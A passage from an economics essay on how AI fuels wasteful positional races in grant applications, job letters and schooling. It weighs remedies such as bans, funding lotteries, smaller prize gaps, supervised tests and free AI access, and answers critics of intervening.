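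The ban weakens when one of these conditions fails. In 2016 an investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency found that Russian officials had swapped athletes' urine samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics, so clean athletes competed against a protected team. The founders of the Enhanced Games set out to offer a competition that allows banned drugs. If such an event paid athletes enough, federations would lose some of their power to punish them.

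Few uses of AI meet the same conditions. Chess meets them because players prepare with computers far stronger than any human but may not consult one during a game, and tournament officials can search players for devices. Supervised exams are similar. Homework and cover letters are different because people write them in private and AI text leaves no reliable trace. The NIH's rule against AI-written proposals is hard to enforce for the same reason. China's ban on tutoring companies is also hard to enforce if lessons continue in secret.

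Outside competitors can also undo a ban. If two firms selling accounting software agreed not to use AI, a foreign rival that used it could charge $40 a month instead of $50 and take their customers. The customers would be better off, which is one reason competition law generally forbids such agreements.

Small groups might manage without an authority. Grolleau, Marciano and Mzoughi discuss ways people could bargain over status directly. The parents of one school class know one another, and about half the parents in the experiments with AI subscriptions said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI. But the class competes with every other class in the country for university places, so an agreement among its parents to keep AI away from their children would lower those children's rank if AI really improved their chances.

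### Lotteries among qualified applicants

In a lottery, nobody gains by improving an entry beyond the standard for joining the draw. Research funders have tried lotteries most, and AI has given them another reason to use them. Applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

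In the earlier example, 100 researchers had ideas worth 1 to 100 days of work, and a funder chose 20 by ranking their proposals. Competition left a net gain of only 210 days. Suppose the funder instead enters every proposal that shows ten days' work in a lottery. The 67 researchers with the best ideas apply and spend a total of 670 days. The 20 funded ideas are together worth 1,340 days on average, for a net gain of 670. The funder supports weaker ideas than before, but this loss is much smaller than the saving in effort.

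The saving depends on a low standard for entry. If a proposal needs 40 days' work to enter the draw, the net gain drops to 360. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* shows that a performance threshold followed by a lottery can produce the most total effort, because people who would stay out of a strict ranking think they have a chance. That would suit a university that wants all its applicants to study, but not a funder trying to save researchers' time.

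Evidence from New Zealand suggests that lotteries don't save researchers much time. Its Health Research Council has drawn lots for small "Explorer" grants since 2013, but applicants must first convince a panel that their idea is viable and could transform its field. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed the applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 75 percent said the lottery made no difference to how long they spent on the application, and 16 percent said they spent less time.

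In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began drawing lots for small grants among applications that meet a quality threshold, as about 60 percent do. Applicant numbers then rose by about 70 percent, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). ChatGPT also came out in 2022, so AI might explain some of the rise. But *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with the academy's fellowships, which kept ordinary review, and attributes about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery. A lottery meant partly to reduce assessors' work has therefore given them more applications to check, though each check is simpler.

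A German foundation for innovation in higher education saves more by holding the lottery before peer review. In 2024, applicants to its Freiraum program sent 6,033 outlines of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 at random and let those applicants write full proposals, and reviewers chose 152 to fund. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in people's time, 68 percent less than the €13.1 million it would have cost if all applicants had written full proposals.

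The €13.1 million comes from a simulation that relies on applicants' own estimates of their hours and of how likely they would have been to write a full proposal without the draw. People may overestimate that likelihood. By the applicants' averages, an outline took nearly 11 hours, including collaborators' time, and a full proposal 72, so all the outlines together took about twice as long as the 461 full proposals that applicants sent in. AI could cut the time for an outline to minutes, but it would also make it easy to send in many, so the funder would have to allow only one per person.

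Lotteries seem to change who applies more than who succeeds. At the British Academy, researchers of Asian heritage submitted 13 percent of applications and won 11 percent of awards before the lottery, and 19 and 17 percent afterwards. Their share of awards was two points below their share of applications both times, so the gain came from more of them applying. In Germany, women's share of applications rose from 41 to 45 percent and their share of awards from 38 to about 47 percent. But the earlier round gave places to the first people to apply, so the figures don't compare a lottery with ordinary peer review. The Volkswagen Foundation reports that after it introduced a partial lottery, women's share of approved proposals rose from one in six to one in four, matching their share of applications.

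Researchers are divided about whether lotteries are fair. In the German survey, about half of the applicants preferred the lottery, and 84 percent preferred it for the workload, but only 35 percent thought it fairer than ordinary review. In New Zealand, 78 percent of winners found the lottery acceptable, compared with 44 percent of applicants the panel had turned down.

A lottery wastes information if reviewers can tell good proposals from bad. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested this on 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected. Those with the highest average reviewer scores later attracted clearly more citations than a random draw would have. Wang could verify citations for only 70 percent of the papers, and citations are a crude measure of value. The comparison also drew from all the rejected papers, whereas most funders draw only from proposals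 that reviewers consider good enough.

Reviewers' scores are less informative near the line between funding and rejection. Wang cites a study of Australian grants in which 59 percent of the funded proposals would sometimes have been rejected by a different set of reviewers. The Swiss National Science Foundation therefore treats each proposal's rank as a range, and since 2022 its panels have been able to draw lots among proposals whose range crosses the funding line, as Huxiu describes. This avoids a weakness of drawing lots among all proposals above a threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that such a draw can fund a proposal clearly worse than one it rejects.

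The Swiss design protects the best proposals but saves applicants little work, since they still gain by scoring above the uncertain range. The German design saves the most work but rejects most good ideas unread. A funder that receives thousands of polished, similar proposals written with AI loses less by using the German design than one whose reviewers can still tell proposals apart.

### Changing the prize

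The ten rivals together spend 90 percent of the prize's value, so if the winner gained $5,000 instead of $10,000, they would spend $4,500 instead of $9,000. Narrowing the gap between winning and losing reduces waste without having to detect AI use, and it works whether people compete with money or time. But it also weakens the incentive to do useful things, such as learning medicine.

Adding places can have the same effect. In the example of the 100 researchers, suppose the funder splits each of its 20 grants in two and each half produces half the benefit. The 40 winners then spend 30 days each, and the net gain almost doubles, from 210 days to 410. Splitting a grant fails when a project needs the whole sum, for example to buy a telescope. New university places help if students want the teaching, but they help less if students want the rank, because employers can still look for the top tenth.

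Coarser grades reduce the reward for small improvements. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* proposed replacing applications' final scores with three categories: "most competitive" for the top quarter, "competitive" for the next quarter, and "not discussed". More polishing would not raise the category of an applicant safely in the top quarter, but an applicant near a boundary would gain more from it than before, because a tiny improvement could move her up a category.

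Coarser grades also give more power to whoever chooses within a category. The NIH wants its staff to weigh the agency's priorities along with reviewers' judgments. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog, objects that outsiders could no longer see when the agency passes over an application at the 3rd percentile (near the top) and funds one at the 18th, since both would count as "most competitive". A lottery within the category would remove that discretion, but it would also prevent staff from using any expertise they have.

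### Changing the test

None of these measures restores the information that employers or teachers lose when a signal stops working. Employers and teachers need a test that AI does not make equally easy for everyone, such as an exam in a hall or a supervised work trial. The obstacle is usually the cost of running it.

A draw can help with that. Suppose 100 applicants meet the basic requirements for a job, and the employer picks ten at random for a one-hour trial. The trials take ten hours instead of 100. If a quarter of the 100 applicants are strong, the chance of finding at least one strong candidate among the ten is 95 percent. If only one in 20 is strong, the chance drops to 42 percent. The method suits jobs that many people could do well, but it is a poor way to find a rare talent.

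Checking verified records, such as employers' ratings of past jobs, takes less effort than running a trial. These records are also harder to produce with a chatbot, but newcomers don't have them. A site could offer each newcomer one small paid job that an employer rates, so that they can get a first record without needing a persuasive letter.

### Free AI for everyone

Equal access can make a race fairer without ending it. If a government gave the ten rivals in the contest model the same AI tool for free, no one would win by being the only one able to afford it, but the rivals would still spend $9,000 in total.

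The race may also move to something the government does not supply. The parents in the bidding experiments mostly wanted an upgrade from a free version. If schools gave every pupil the better version, richer families could still pay for a human tutor who shows a child how to use it. Free access is most useful for tools that teach, because pupils who don't rise in rank still learn. For letters that everyone can now write equally well, free access mainly makes them lose their value as a signal faster.

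### Objections to interfering

Some critics argue that policy should not cater to envy. The economist Donald Boudreaux compares concern for rank to prejudice against foreigners, arguing that both are natural but neither should be written into law. Frank replies that people compete for rank because schools and employers reward it. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank (2004) applies John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict freedom only to prevent harm to others, and argues that many positional races do tangible economic harm. This answers the envy objection in every case of AI assistance where an employer, university or funder does the ranking.

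Frank also argues that motives are irrelevant, since nobody would tolerate bank robbery just because it springs from greed. This comparison is weaker because the greedy robber causes harm, while the envious neighbor suffers it, and people disagree about whether hurt feelings are a harm that others should pay to prevent. The envy objection therefore has some force against taxing large houses, but little against limiting grant applications.

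Others doubt that anyone can measure concern for rank well enough to tax it. Frank and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein estimated that if relative living standards matter, the government should raise its value for a statistical life from about $4 million to between $4.7 million and $7 million. A critic at the Cato Institute complains that Frank first cited fairly equal pay within firms as evidence that workers care about rank, then kept his conclusion when the gap between managers' and other workers' pay widened.

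The critics are right that the evidence cannot support a precise tax rate. Frank's claim that positional races waste more than every other kind of market failure also goes well beyond the evidence. But a conference that charges $100 for a second paper can adjust the fee based on how many submissions it gets and how long reviewers take, without knowing how much its authors care about rank.

The third objection is that restraint sacrifices real gains. McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, rely on Joseph Schumpeter's observation that capitalism often turns luxuries into necessities. People who pay a lot for early versions of a product help finance the cheap ones that everybody buys later. Frank answers that his tax would move money from consumption to investment, which should make the economy grow faster. Even if that is true overall,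 the tax might still slow down particular inventions that depend on rich customers.

The most serious objection to restricting AI use is that the same subscription pays for a pointless tenth draft and for a correct diagnosis. Frank describes cuts in positional spending as essentially painless, but a general cut in AI use would not be. This is an argument for changing the competition rather than restricting AI.

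### Matching remedies to outcomes

| What AI use leads to | Where it happens | What is likely to help | What is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort keeps rising for a fixed prize | Tutoring, mass job applications, grant proposals | Limits per person, fees for extra entries, smaller prize gaps, lotteries with a low bar for entry | Free AI as the only measure, taxes on subscriptions |
| The signal stops separating candidates | Cover letters, grades based on homework | Supervised exams, work trials, a draw to decide who gets a trial | AI detectors, bans on work done in private |
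| The output is worth more than it costs | Software that customers use, sound research, tutoring that explains | Wider access, or nothing | Bans and general taxes on AI |

Competitions often need two remedies. A limit on job applications gives employers fewer letters to read, but the letters remain uninformative, so employers also need to replace them with a trial. A supervised exam makes grades informative again but gives families more reason to pay for preparation, so a country with Korea's problem would also need to reduce the prize or the spending.

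Doing nothing is best when customers, patients or readers receive most of the benefit, even if the people who use AI gain no advantage over one another. It is also best when whoever pays for the race can stop it, as Meta and Amazon did when employees competed to use the most tokens. Some races are too small to be worth regulating. Frank accepts that people would find laws against minor cases meddlesome. If ten applicants each spend $20 on better cover letters, they lose less than it would cost to police them, as long as the employer still hires the right person.
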